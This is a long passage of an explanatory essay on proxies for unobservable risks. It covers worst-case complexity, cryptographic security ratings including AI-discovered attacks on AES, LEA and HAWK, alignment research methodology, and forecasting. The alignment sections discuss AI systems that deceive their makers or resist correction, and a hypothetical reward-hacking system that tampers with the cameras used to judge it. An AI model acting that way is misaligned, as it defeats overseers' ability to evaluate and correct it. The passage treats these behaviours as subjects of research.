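With ten variables and 20 limits, the last two factors alone come to about 10^167. Such a problem has at most 184,756 corners, so visiting all of them would take fewer steps than the bound. The theorem was important because it replaced an exponential growth rate with a polynomial one, though its numbers were too large to use in practice.

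After two decades of improvements by several groups, Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, brought the main term down to

σ^(−1/2) × d^(11/4) × (log n)^(7/4).

Halving the noise multiplies the 2001 bound by about a billion and the new one by 1.4. Bach and Huiberts also proved that, for some inputs, the number of steps every version of the simplex method needs grows nearly as fast as the new bound as the noise shrinks, so nobody can improve the exponent of σ. Those inputs are enormous, with 64 million limits for three variables and 1% noise. For ten variables, 20 limits and 1% noise, the new formula without its unknown constant gives tens of thousands of steps, while Dantzig's experience suggests fewer than 30.

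Huiberts has since co-written *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025), a detailed criticism of smoothed analysis as an explanation. It points out that random noise turns all the zeros in a real linear program into small non-zero numbers. If the noise affects only the coefficients that were already non-zero, a version of the Klee–Minty trap still works against one well-known rule. Software manuals also tell users to enter data as precisely as possible because rounding can slow the solver down, whereas smoothed analysis predicts that more noise makes it faster. Real coefficients can also depend on one another in ways that independent noise destroys. In one standard test problem, random changes of 0.1% to the coefficients of one limit made the original solution violate that limit by 150% on average.

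Bach and colleagues instead began by reading the source code and manuals of working solvers and talking to their developers. They found that the major solvers are designed to make tiny random changes to the limits, typically around a millionth, which is about the error already allowed in an answer. They then proved that a simplex method with this feature takes polynomial time on suitably scaled data, without any noise in the coefficients. Their model still assumes exact arithmetic and a rule for choosing edges that suits the proof, but it is a better explanation because its main assumptions describe things people can observe.

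Each of these repairs depended on knowing how fast the simplex method is in practice. People had run it on many problems, so they could see that the worst case was misleading and judge whether a new measure was better. Someone who uses a worst case as a proxy for the probability of a catastrophe has no such record to check the proxy against.

### An excellent growth rate that nobody can use

Worst-case complexity can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making an impractical algorithm look good. *Galactic Algorithms* (2010), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, uses its title as a name for algorithms that nobody runs despite their excellent growth rates. The matrix multiplication methods with the lowest known growth rates are examples.

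A matrix is a grid of numbers. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices uses n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the product, or n³ in total. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works when each entry is itself a block of a larger matrix, so doubling n increases the number of multiplications sevenfold instead of eightfold, and the total grows as about n^2.81 instead of n³. For matrices with 1,024 rows, this reduces the number of multiplications from about 1.07 billion to 282 million.

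Algorithms can multiply two n × n matrices in a number of steps that grows as a power of n. The *exponent of matrix multiplication*, ω, is the smallest power they can reach or get arbitrarily close to. It must be at least 2, because the answer has n² entries. By 2024 researchers had lowered the upper bound to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI published an AI-generated proof in October 2026 that ω is at most 9/4, and a proof on 24 November that it is exactly 9/4, with the exponent formalised in the proof checker Lean.

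The growth rate leaves out the constant in front of it. Suppose the schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ operations and a new one takes 2,000,000 × n^2.25. The new method takes fewer operations only when n^0.75 exceeds a million, which means n must exceed 100 million. A matrix of that size has 10^16 entries and would fill about 80 million gigabytes of memory. If the constant were a thousand times larger, n would have to exceed a trillion.

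The real constants are worse than this example can convey. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave an explicit algorithm for the 9/4 bound and called it "galactic", with enormous constants. It rests on a trick that extracts c + 2 results from c multiplications of polynomials. The exponent it can approach depends on c:

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 this is 2.367, slightly better than the 2024 record. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 2.25 only as c grows without limit. The algorithm also has to repeat the trick in many variables before it saves anything, which makes the smallest useful matrix even larger.

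The lower bound is more useful at ordinary sizes, but still not very useful. According to Maier, the November paper also shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices always takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For 1,024 rows that is about three million, roughly a hundredth of the number Strassen's method uses. Engineers can still look for methods that use fewer operations than Strassen's, or make each operation faster.

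### Why the proxy still produced progress

Worst-case analysis ranks the simplex method poorly and galactic algorithms highly, but Roughgarden credits it with leading researchers to thousands of new algorithms, many of them useful. He gives it a middling grade for ranking algorithms and a poor one for predicting the speed of complicated ones, but praises it as a way to organise the search for better algorithms.

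In linear programming, worst-case complexity was a poor guide to the practical speed of one algorithm and a better guide to that of another. In 1979 the ellipsoid algorithm showed that linear programs could be solved in polynomial time, but it was too slow in practice to replace the simplex method. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar introduced an interior-point method, which also runs in polynomial time and moves through the middle of the solid instead of along its edges. Its descendants compete with the simplex method in practice and sometimes beat it.

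Worst-case results are also easy to combine. If a program calls a sorting routine 50 times, and each call takes at most 9,000 comparisons, the calls together take at most 450,000. Averages are less dependable, because the program may produce the lists that the routine handles badly. If the program always gives insertion sort its lists in reverse order, each call takes twice the average of 250,000 comparisons. Strassen's method also relies on combination, since it builds a fast method for large matrices from one for small matrices.

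A worst-case guarantee covers every input, so it holds even when an attacker chooses the input. Attackers have slowed down web servers by sending them data designed to trigger a program's slowest behaviour, and good average performance on ordinary traffic does not protect against this. Roughgarden considers it sensible to assume malicious input in security but "rather paranoid" elsewhere.

Finally, people can prove each other wrong about worst-case complexity. For 25 years, experience had encouraged the hope that the simplex method was always fast. Klee and Minty disproved this with a family of examples that a student can check by hand. OpenAI's November proof contradicts the widespread expectation that ω is 2, and its formal version is written so that a computer can check it. Neither result required anyone to run a program for billions of years or build a matrix with 10^16 entries.

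### Aaronson's criterion

In *Reform AI Alignment* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had taken leave from the University of Texas to work on AI safety at OpenAI, treated this last virtue as a general condition for scientific progress. He argued that a science generally needs either empirical data or a clear mathematical theory, because researchers need "something external to yourself that can tell you when you're wrong".

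Aaronson gave examples in an interview the same year with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety. Theorists of quantum computing worked for decades with almost no relevant experiments, but they had an exact definition of a quantum computer. Researchers who train neural networks had little theory to explain their success, but they could try things and measure the results. String theorists have lacked both experiments and an exact definition of their subject, and Aaronson thought they had progressed by finding fragments of it that they could define precisely. He believed that AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, had also lacked both until recent models gave researchers something to test.

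However, theory and data reveal different mistakes, as the simplex method shows. Mathematics could show that a claimed worst-case bound was false, but people had to watch programs run to learn that the worst case was the wrong thing to measure. Researchers with a clear theory and no data can be right about every theorem and still be studying a quantity that has little to do with their target. Aaronson's condition is a reasonable minimum for a proxy, but meeting it with theory alone leaves the link between proxy and target untested.

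There is also the objection that using the criterion to choose what to work on draws people towards problems they can solve, which may not be the ones that matter. Filan raised a version of this, suggesting that the frightening problems may appear only in systems unlike today's, such as ones that can anticipate what their makers want and deceive them. Safety methods that work on current models might then not work on those systems.

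Aaronson replied that the ability to deceive will probably develop gradually, as other abilities have, so researchers will see clumsy attempts first and can learn from them. He compared this to P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Nobody knows how far away a solution is, but theorists have solved a series of problems that, as far as he can tell, had to be solved first.

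That is a good defence where such a route exists. His answer is weaker for a sudden jump to a far more capable and deceptive system. He said such a jump would probably leave people doomed, so there is more to gain from working on the gradual case. He also suggested that if today's models have no connection with dangerous ones, there may be less to worry about, which is hard to reconcile with his first remark. If the two kinds of model are unconnected, the danger could be remote, or it could arrive without useful warning. Seismologists can extrapolate from small earthquakes because they have reasons to think that large ones work the same way. Research on a tractable substitute for a catastrophe needs a similar reason.

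### Taking the worst case of a catastrophe

A worst case is a maximum over a set of cases, so analysts must first define the set. "All lists of 1,000 numbers" is a precise set, unlike "everything that could happen to a nuclear reactor." If analysts allow any event, including a direct hit by an asteroid, every reactor has the same worst case. They have to leave some events out, and that choice can matter more than the analysis that follows. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi left out waves as high as the one that struck in 2011, so even a guarantee that the plant could withstand every wave it did consider would not have saved the plant.

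Even with a well-defined set, the worst case may fail to distinguish between the options. Roughgarden's example is the small, fast memory in which a computer keeps copies of recently used data. When the memory is full, the computer must discard something. For any fixed rule, an adversary can always request the item just discarded, so every rule fails 100% of the time in the worst case. In practice, discarding whatever has gone unused for longest works better than most alternatives. Policies against global catastrophes can also have the same worst case, if extinction remains possible under all of them.

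Computer scientists avoid the tie by making the guarantee depend on something measurable. Real programs tend to request the same items repeatedly. If every run of n requests involves at most about √n different items, then a memory that holds 10,000 items and discards the least recently used will lack the requested item on fewer than 1% of requests. Levee engineers give a similar guarantee when they promise that a town will stay dry as long as the river is below four metres. The promise contains no probability, but people can measure the river's height, and the only remaining uncertainty is how likely the river is to rise above four metres.

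Guarantees of this kind can also correct the multiplication in an event tree. For the hypothetical reactor, multiplying the two generators' failure rates of 0.02 gave too low a figure because some causes disable both. If engineers could establish that the second generator fails at most 12% of the time, even when the first has failed, they could multiply 0.02 by 0.12 to get an upper bound of 0.0024 on the probability that both fail. Establishing the 12% limit is hard because it requires evidence about conditions that seldom occur.

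Claims about worst-case complexity can be refuted, and this feature carries over best to catastrophic risk. If a company claims that no two failures can together melt its reactor's core, a critic can refute the claim on paper by finding one pair that would. A critic can't do this with a claim that the core will melt less than once in a million years, because a century without an accident is consistent with that rate and with much higher ones. A proxy for catastrophic risk is therefore more useful if it comes with a stated set of scenarios and a claim that holds for all of them. But a critic who fails to find a counterexample has learned nothing about scenarios outside the set.

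When the threat comes from an intelligent opponent, it makes sense to assume that the opponent will find the weakest point. Showing that the attacker's task is hard in the worst case is therefore not enough. A code is worthless if most of its keys can be found in a minute, even if the hardest would take a billion years, so cryptographers need problems that are hard on almost every input.

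## Cost of the best known attack as a stand-in for the chance of failure

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and billions of people rely on a handful of ciphers for banking, messaging and software updates. Any weakness in a cipher has been in its mathematics since it was designed, rather than developing through wear as it might in a diesel generator, and the uncertainty is about whether an attacker will find it. Nobody can observe the chance that someone will break one of these ciphers in the next twenty years, so cryptographers look instead at the cost of the best known attack, the years of expert scrutiny a cipher has survived, and proofs that breaking it would also solve a problem they believe is hard.

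### Bits of security

The simplest attack is to try every key. A key of 128 binary digits, or bits, has 2^128 possible values, and a computer that tested a trillion a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. If the fastest known attack takes about 2^k steps, the system has k *bits of security*, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work.

A system's security rating in bits can be much lower than the length of its key. Elliptic curve cryptography, which protects much of the web's traffic, commonly uses 256-bit keys. But a well-known method finds the key in a number of steps that is roughly the square root of the number of possible keys, so these systems have been rated at 128 bits.

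The best known attack gives only an upper bound on the work needed to break a system. If that attack takes 2^128 steps, breaking the system takes *at most* 2^128 steps, but the defender wants to know that it takes at least that many. Nobody has proved such a lower bound for any cipher in everyday use. The rating therefore drops whenever someone finds a faster attack, and almost nothing can raise it.

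Designers leave a margin for better attacks. If an attack a million times faster appears, a 128-bit system loses 20 bits, and breaking it is still far out of reach. Researchers also try to break weakened versions of a cipher. AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, repeats a scrambling operation for ten rounds when its key has 128 bits, so they attack versions with fewer rounds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview made the best attack of one type on seven-round AES 200 to 800 times faster, a gain of about 8 to 10 bits. The attack remains impractical because it requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker.

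The model made more progress on LEA, a 24-round cipher for small devices. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. The new one needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. An analyst who tracks only the number of rounds that attackers can break would miss this large drop in the work needed to break 13 rounds, because the number is still 13.

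### Years of survived attack

A security rating is more credible if many experts have tried to lower it, but how much more depends on the experts. Let h be the chance that a new system has a serious weakness, and d the chance that reviewers would find the weakness if it existed. After a review that finds nothing, the chance of a weakness is

h(1 − d) / (1 − hd).

Suppose h is 0.3. A clean review lowers the chance to about 4% if the reviewers would catch nine weaknesses in ten, but only to 26% if they would catch two in ten. Both reviews might have lasted two years, and their written records would look the same.

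SIKE was an encryption system designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* recounts that it had passed early tests by NIST, the US standards agency, before researchers broke it in 2022 with about an hour of computation. The idea behind SIKE had been public since 2011, and its designers intended the smallest version to be roughly as strong as 128-bit AES. An hour on a laptop is about 2^43 steps, so the attack removed about 85 bits of security at once, more than any ordinary margin would cover. The attack used a theorem from 1997. Finding it required someone who knew that area of mathematics, so more years of review by the same people might not have helped.

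The public record also omits attacks that their discoverers keep secret. In the 1970s, designers at IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA) knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful technique that academics published only around 1990. Until then, a cipher could survive every published attack and still be vulnerable to one the NSA knew.

### Proofs that rest on another problem

Some cryptographic systems come with a proof that anyone who could break them could also solve a famous problem. In Michael Rabin's 1979 scheme, N is the product of two secret prime numbers. Reading a message without the key requires finding a square root modulo N, which is a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by N.

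Suppose a machine can find such roots, and N is 77. You pick a number at random, say 9, whose square, 81, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77. Given 4, the machine may return 2, whose square is also 4. The difference between 9 and 2 is 7, which divides 77, so you have found the secret primes, 7 and 11. The machine might instead return 9 or 68, which reveal nothing, but its answer can't depend on which root you started from, so each attempt works half the time. If factoring N is infeasible, building the machine must be infeasible too.

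Rabin's proof does not show that factoring is hard. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, notes that such proofs connect an attack to a particular mathematical problem, whose difficulty remains an open question. These proofs let experts study one problem instead of fifty systems, but they also create a common cause of failure, because solving that problem would break all fifty.

Factoring is easy for many numbers, including every even one, so a designer who relies on its difficulty must also assume that randomly chosen products of large primes are among the hard cases.

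### Ajtai's link between random and worst cases

In 1996 the computer scientist Miklós Ajtai closed this second gap for a different family of problems. A *lattice* is the regular grid of points you get by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of a few starting vectors. If the starting vectors are (17, 10) and (12, 7), ten times the second minus seven times the first is (1, 0), and no nonzero vector in the lattice is shorter. Such combinations are easy to find in two dimensions but hard to find in several hundred, because the running time of the best general methods known grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

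Ajtai considered a puzzle in which the solver is given a table of random numbers and must multiply its columns by small whole numbers, not all zero, so that the results add up to zero modulo some number q. He proved that anyone who could quickly solve even a modest share of these puzzles could also quickly find fairly short vectors in *every* lattice of a related dimension.

1. Take any lattice, however awkward, and some vectors in it that are longer than you would like.
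2. Use them to generate many random lattice points, and record which cell of a fine grid each point falls in. The cell positions are almost perfectly random, so they form one of Ajtai's puzzles.
3. Solve the puzzle. When you combine the points using the solution, the cell positions cancel. Only the small offsets within the cells remain, and they add up to a lattice vector shorter than those you started with.
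4. Repeat with the shorter vectors until they stop shrinking.

Worst-case hardness is normally too weak for cryptography, but Ajtai's theorem makes it strong enough. If no fast method works on all lattices, then none works on more than a tiny share of the random puzzles, so a designer can pick keys at random.

The theorem does not prove that the lattice problem is hard, even in the worst case. It also concerns "fairly short" vectors, which are easier to find than the shortest. It describes how the difficulty grows as the dimension increases, so it gives little guidance about a key of a particular size. To keep keys small, most practical systems use *structured* lattices, which have a repeating algebraic pattern. The corresponding proofs refer only to the hardest structured lattices, and the pattern might help an attacker. No such proof covers programming errors, which Anthropic had already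 used Claude to find in several major cryptographic libraries.

### HAWK

HAWK, a lattice-based scheme for digital signatures (which prove who sent a message), was a candidate in a NIST competition for methods that resist quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with an Anthropic researcher who did not specialize in lattices, then found a much better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000.

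An earlier published proof had shown that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would allow an attack, but two years of review had not settled whether anyone could do so. The model found such a symmetry. One of its agents rejected the idea as infeasible before a second made it work.

Anthropic gave figures for the smallest version of HAWK, and The Hacker News (2026) reported the company's estimates for the others.

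| Version | Bits before | Bits after | Attack is cheaper by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 64 | 38 | 67 million |
| HAWK-512 | 150 | 108 | 4 trillion |
| HAWK-1024 | 288 | 182 | 8 × 10^31 |

At a trillion steps a second, breaking HAWK-256 would once have taken seven months and would now take less than a third of a second. The larger versions are still impractical to attack. Anthropic says the attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, meaning that users would need keys twice as long for the same protection, but the security level, measured in bits, fell by 28% to 41%.

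Longer keys would have removed much of HAWK's appeal, and its designers withdrew it. According to Qtonic Quantum, a company that writes about quantum security, the withdrawal came 17 hours after the attack was published. The designers had known about the attack since June. Nobody was using HAWK to protect real data, so the competition served NIST's purpose of finding weaknesses before deployment.

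The margin in the larger versions held up well against the attack, but two years of review had missed the weakness. Anyone who had put d, the reviewers' chance of finding a weakness, at 0.9 should now lower it for the other candidates as well as for HAWK. The attack doesn't apply to those candidates, but many of the same experts reviewed them by similar methods.

### The November lattice papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four more papers on lattices, the work of an unreleased Claude model. One describes an attack and the other three support the security of lattice systems, according to Martin (2026) in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. The attack runs on quantum computers and works on some structured lattices. Its running time is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the size n but far more slowly than 2^n.

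As with galactic algorithms, a better growth rate may not help at the sizes people use. Suppose an old attack takes 2^n steps and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²). At n = 256, the old attack takes 2^256 steps and the new one takes 2^1280. At n = 4,096, the new attack is faster, taking 2^2880 steps compared with 2^4096 for the old one.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, reached a similar conclusion about the real attack. Against NIST's two main standards, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already infeasible. Even for the smallest keys, it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The new method's advantage also appears only as n grows, but both standards keep n at 256 and gain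 strength by adding more components of that size.

The panel expects the attack to improve but does not know whether the improvements will let someone break the standards with less computation. The standards' security in bits has not changed, but the assumption behind the hardness proofs for structured lattices looks weaker than it did in October. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) is right that weakening such an assumption need not break a standard. The bits matter more to someone protecting a payment this week, while the new growth rate is a reason to worry for someone whose files must stay secret until 2060.

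Anthropic also reported that it found no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group counts these findings, with the supporting proofs, as meaningful evidence for the security of systems built on unstructured lattices. A strong attacker's failure to find a better attack deserves that weight for the same reason that a high d makes a clean review more reassuring.

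The panel recommended continuing the move to the new standards, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. It also asked NIST to standardise a wider variety of designs, even if some were less efficient. Similarly, an engineer might buy a second generator from a different maker so that one design flaw is less likely to disable both.

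In a short statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to adopt them faster. The statement contains no cost estimate, so outsiders can learn more from the panel's assessment.

### Weaknesses in systems already in use

A separate set of findings may be more serious. On 2 December US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. They added that these weaknesses "have always existed" and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

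The companies did not name the systems. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, relays a New York Times report that the weakness is in elliptic curve cryptography, which dates from the 1980s. If the report is right, elliptic curve cryptography lasted about ten times as long as HAWK did. How much security was lost is not public. A fall from 128 bits to 100 would give organisations years to replace their systems, while a fall to 50 would be an emergency.

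The easiest possible attack took no more effort in 2025 than it does now. The attackers' ability changed, so a system's record of surviving attacks depends on their ability as well as its own security. That record means little without some account of who attacked, what methods they used and how long they tried. The Cryptography Incident Review Group has asked AI companies to publish this information, including which systems resisted and how much effort went into attacking each one.

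A strong reputation discourages people from trying to break a system, so they may have put less effort into attacking it than its age suggests. Claude also gave up when Anthropic first set it to work on AES, on the grounds that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. It found the faster seven-round attack only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for something new.

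Secrecy may make the public record even less informative. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, a question nobody can answer without access to classified information. He also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the agency had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed a "first look" at any future findings. If the most capable attackers can't work or can't publish, another year without new published attacks will be weaker evidence of safety than the last one was.

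### Rejecting a proposal for one plausible failure

AI alignment researchers can't wait for a catastrophe to learn that a safety method fails. In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, proposed a way to find failures on paper. He calls an AI system "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ideas for preventing this depend on facts about what neural networks learn and how they change as they grow. Christiano wants a training method that works however those facts turn out, so he rejects a proposal once he can tell any plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned system.

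The work alternates between inventing a method and looking for a story in which it fails. For example, developers might train an AI system by showing people video of the results of its actions and rewarding the actions they approve of. The system could learn to tamper with the camera instead of doing the job. Adding a second camera doesn't help much, because a more capable system could tamper with both. The inventor has to find a change that rules out the whole class of failure, or start again.

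Christiano's main reason for this approach is speed. Imagining one way a method could fail is often easier than working out how it would behave in practice, so a researcher can discard several ideas in the time it takes to run one large experiment, without harming anyone. Simple, extreme examples are also fair tests, since the method is supposed to work in those cases. The approach can also address systems that don't exist yet, which experiments on current models may not represent.

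This rule can reject methods that would work. If a proposal fails only when a network learns some peculiar way of reasoning, and there is a 2% chance of that, the rule rejects a proposal with a 98% chance of success. Christiano accepts that his standard is much stricter than success in practice requires, and that it may be impossible to meet. He argues that the search is still worth attempting, because the stricter standard makes progress faster and a method that met it would not depend on a lucky guess about neural networks. A rejected proposal also has some value, because the story of how it could fail identifies the assumption it depends on, which other researchers may be able to test.

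Cryptographers are just as strict. HAWK-512 still had 108 bits of security and would probably have protected its users, but its designers gave it up. They could do so because NIST had other candidates. Alignment researchers may have no other method that holds up in every failure scenario, so wrongly rejecting one would do more harm.

The feedback is also less conclusive than in cryptography. Anthropic's attack on HAWK came with code that anyone can run to check whether it recovers the key. By contrast, researchers have to judge whether a story about a future AI system is plausible, and their prior expectations differ. Christiano regards egregious misalignment as a somewhat strange way to fail, while others expect it by default. A method that survives has been tested only against the stories its critics thought of, so its record depends on those critics as much as HAWK's did on its reviewers.

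The rule is best suited to research when there is still time to start again. It doesn't help a developer who must choose today between two methods that each have a plausible story of failure, because it rejects both. Choosing between them requires judging which story is more likely to come true.

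## Asking forecasters which near-term events would change their estimates

Forecasters who predict elections, wars and epidemics can improve with practice because they soon find out how accurate they were. Since 2011, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues have used tournaments to find *superforecasters*, people whose predictions are consistently more accurate than almost everyone else's. A superforecaster can also estimate the probability of human extinction by 2100, which gives an easily obtained proxy for the actual risk. But nobody can score that forecast until 2100, or at all if humans have gone extinct by then.

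Researchers have responded by scoring forecasters against one another, and by asking them which nearer events would change their estimates.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

In *reciprocal scoring*, organisers divide strong forecasters into separate teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median estimate. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed it for questions about human extinction and similar disasters. Forecasters learn their scores within days, even if the question will take fifty years to resolve.

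The method can reward lazy guesses if forecasters expect each other to be lazy. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can guess 0 without thinking, find 100 million with a quick search, or get 500 million from serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. If all three plan to say 0, none of them gains by changing alone, so they can win without doing any work. But if they know that at least one of them always does the serious modelling, and that it leads everyone to the same figure, only 500 million can win. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, the choice people settle on when they have to agree without talking to each other.

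Forecasters might also ignore evidence they think the other team lacks. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A forecaster who finds the article is therefore better off using it, as long as teammates share what they find. Keeping team membership anonymous makes it harder for friends on different teams to coordinate their answers.

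Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could soon be checked. They asked 1,284 people online to predict ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third had the same chance of a prize whatever they answered. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, the group rewarded for matching superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

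The result is encouraging, but the participants could look up yesterday's oil price, and the superforecasters they were trying to match were more accurate. Nobody knows whose estimates of extinction risk are worth matching.

Reciprocal scoring also can't detect an error that everyone shares. Suppose both teams rely on the same table of past epidemics, and a misprint doubles every death toll. Both medians would be a billion instead of 500 million, and every forecaster would get an excellent score. The formal argument for honest answers assumes that each forecaster's information is unbiased, so that individual errors tend to cancel out, but teams that have read the same books may share errors that don't. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that agreement between teams may come from shared misconceptions, and they treat these scores as a "silver-standard" substitute for checking forecasts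 against events.

### Conditional trees

An estimate for 2100 is more useful if the forecaster can name an earlier event that would change it. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find such events, using human extinction caused by AI as their test case. They defined extinction as a fall in world population below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each.

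The interviewee first gave a probability of extinction by 2100. The interviewer then usually asked for an event that could happen by about 2030, had at least a 10% chance, and would raise the estimate a lot. The interviewee gave a new estimate assuming the event had happened, then did the same for a later event, and again for a third. The resulting *conditional tree* looks like an event tree, but its numbers come from one person's beliefs, whereas engineers can get some of the numbers in an event tree by testing generators.

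Interviewees often described events too vaguely to score, so question writers turned the interviews into 75 questions with exact rules for deciding the answer. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, then estimated how likely the events were and how each would change their estimate of the probability of extinction.

### The value of information

An event may be a poor indicator because it is too unlikely or because it would change forecasters' estimates too little. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock give the example of a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would greatly change anyone's estimate of nuclear extinction but has perhaps less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea is much more likely but would barely change the estimate.

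*Value of information* combines the two considerations. Let U be the catastrophe and c the indicator event. When a forecaster's probability for U moves from p to q, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures the size of the change:

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is zero if q equals p, and it grows as they move apart. The forecaster doesn't yet know whether c will happen, so the value of information is the average over both outcomes:

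VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U)).

The most informative thing anyone could learn is whether U itself will happen. That would be worth

−p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p), where p = P(U).

This maximum is the *entropy* of U. McCaslin and colleagues report each score as a percentage of it, because people who are already nearly certain can't expect to learn much. For example, someone who puts the probability of extinction at one in a million can't consistently expect more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of learning something that raises the estimate to 0.1%.

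Suppose a forecaster puts the catastrophe at 1%, gives the indicator a 10% chance, and would raise her estimate to 5% if it happened. Her two possible estimates must average out to the present one:

0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × P(U|not c) = 1%,

so P(U|not c) is about 0.56%. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0.0596 if the indicator happens and 0.0017 if it does not. The value of information is 0.1 × 0.0596 + 0.9 × 0.0017, or 0.0075. The maximum for a 1% risk is 0.0808, so the indicator yields about 9% of it. Other indicators give the same forecaster less:

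| Chance of the indicator | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.56% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.95% | 3% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The fall to 0.56% is easy to overlook. A forecaster who says the indicator would multiply the risk by five must cut her estimate by almost half if it has not happened by the deadline. If she keeps her estimate at 1%, either she never believed her own numbers or she has found a new reason for worry, which she should be able to explain.

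Value of information measures how informative an event is *according to the forecaster's own beliefs*. If an astrologer puts the chance of war at 1%, and thinks that an eclipse with a 10% chance of being visible would raise it to 5%, the eclipse scores 9% of the maximum. This score doesn't depend on whether eclipses are actually related to wars. A high score therefore means that the answer would change the forecaster's estimate, but doesn't show whether the change would be justified.

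A high score also doesn't show that changing the indicator would change the risk. Karger, Monrad and colleagues point out that governments are more likely to require masks when an epidemic is severe. So a forecaster who believes that masks save lives could still predict more deaths if there is a mask mandate than if there isn't. To estimate a policy's effect, the researchers asked forecasters to compare deaths without the policy to deaths if a government imposed it immediately and nothing else changed.

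McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from the trees with ten popular AI questions from public forecasting platforms. Among questions due to resolve in 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative (p = .025, meaning a gap at least this large would arise about one time in forty if there were no real difference). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The best question from the trees scored 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best from the platforms.

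The forecasters were few, and they made some of their estimates in a minute or less. People on forecasting platforms also choose questions they find interesting, so a deliberate search for informative ones ought to do better. The comparison is still a warning against tracking an indicator just because many people talk about it. In 2030 researchers will be able to do a stricter test by checking whether forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would.

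### Track record as a proxy

People who can't check a forecast for 2100 often trust whoever has done best on shorter questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made it possible to test that habit. Between June and October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion had hardly changed either group's estimates.

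By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports the full results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarises them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

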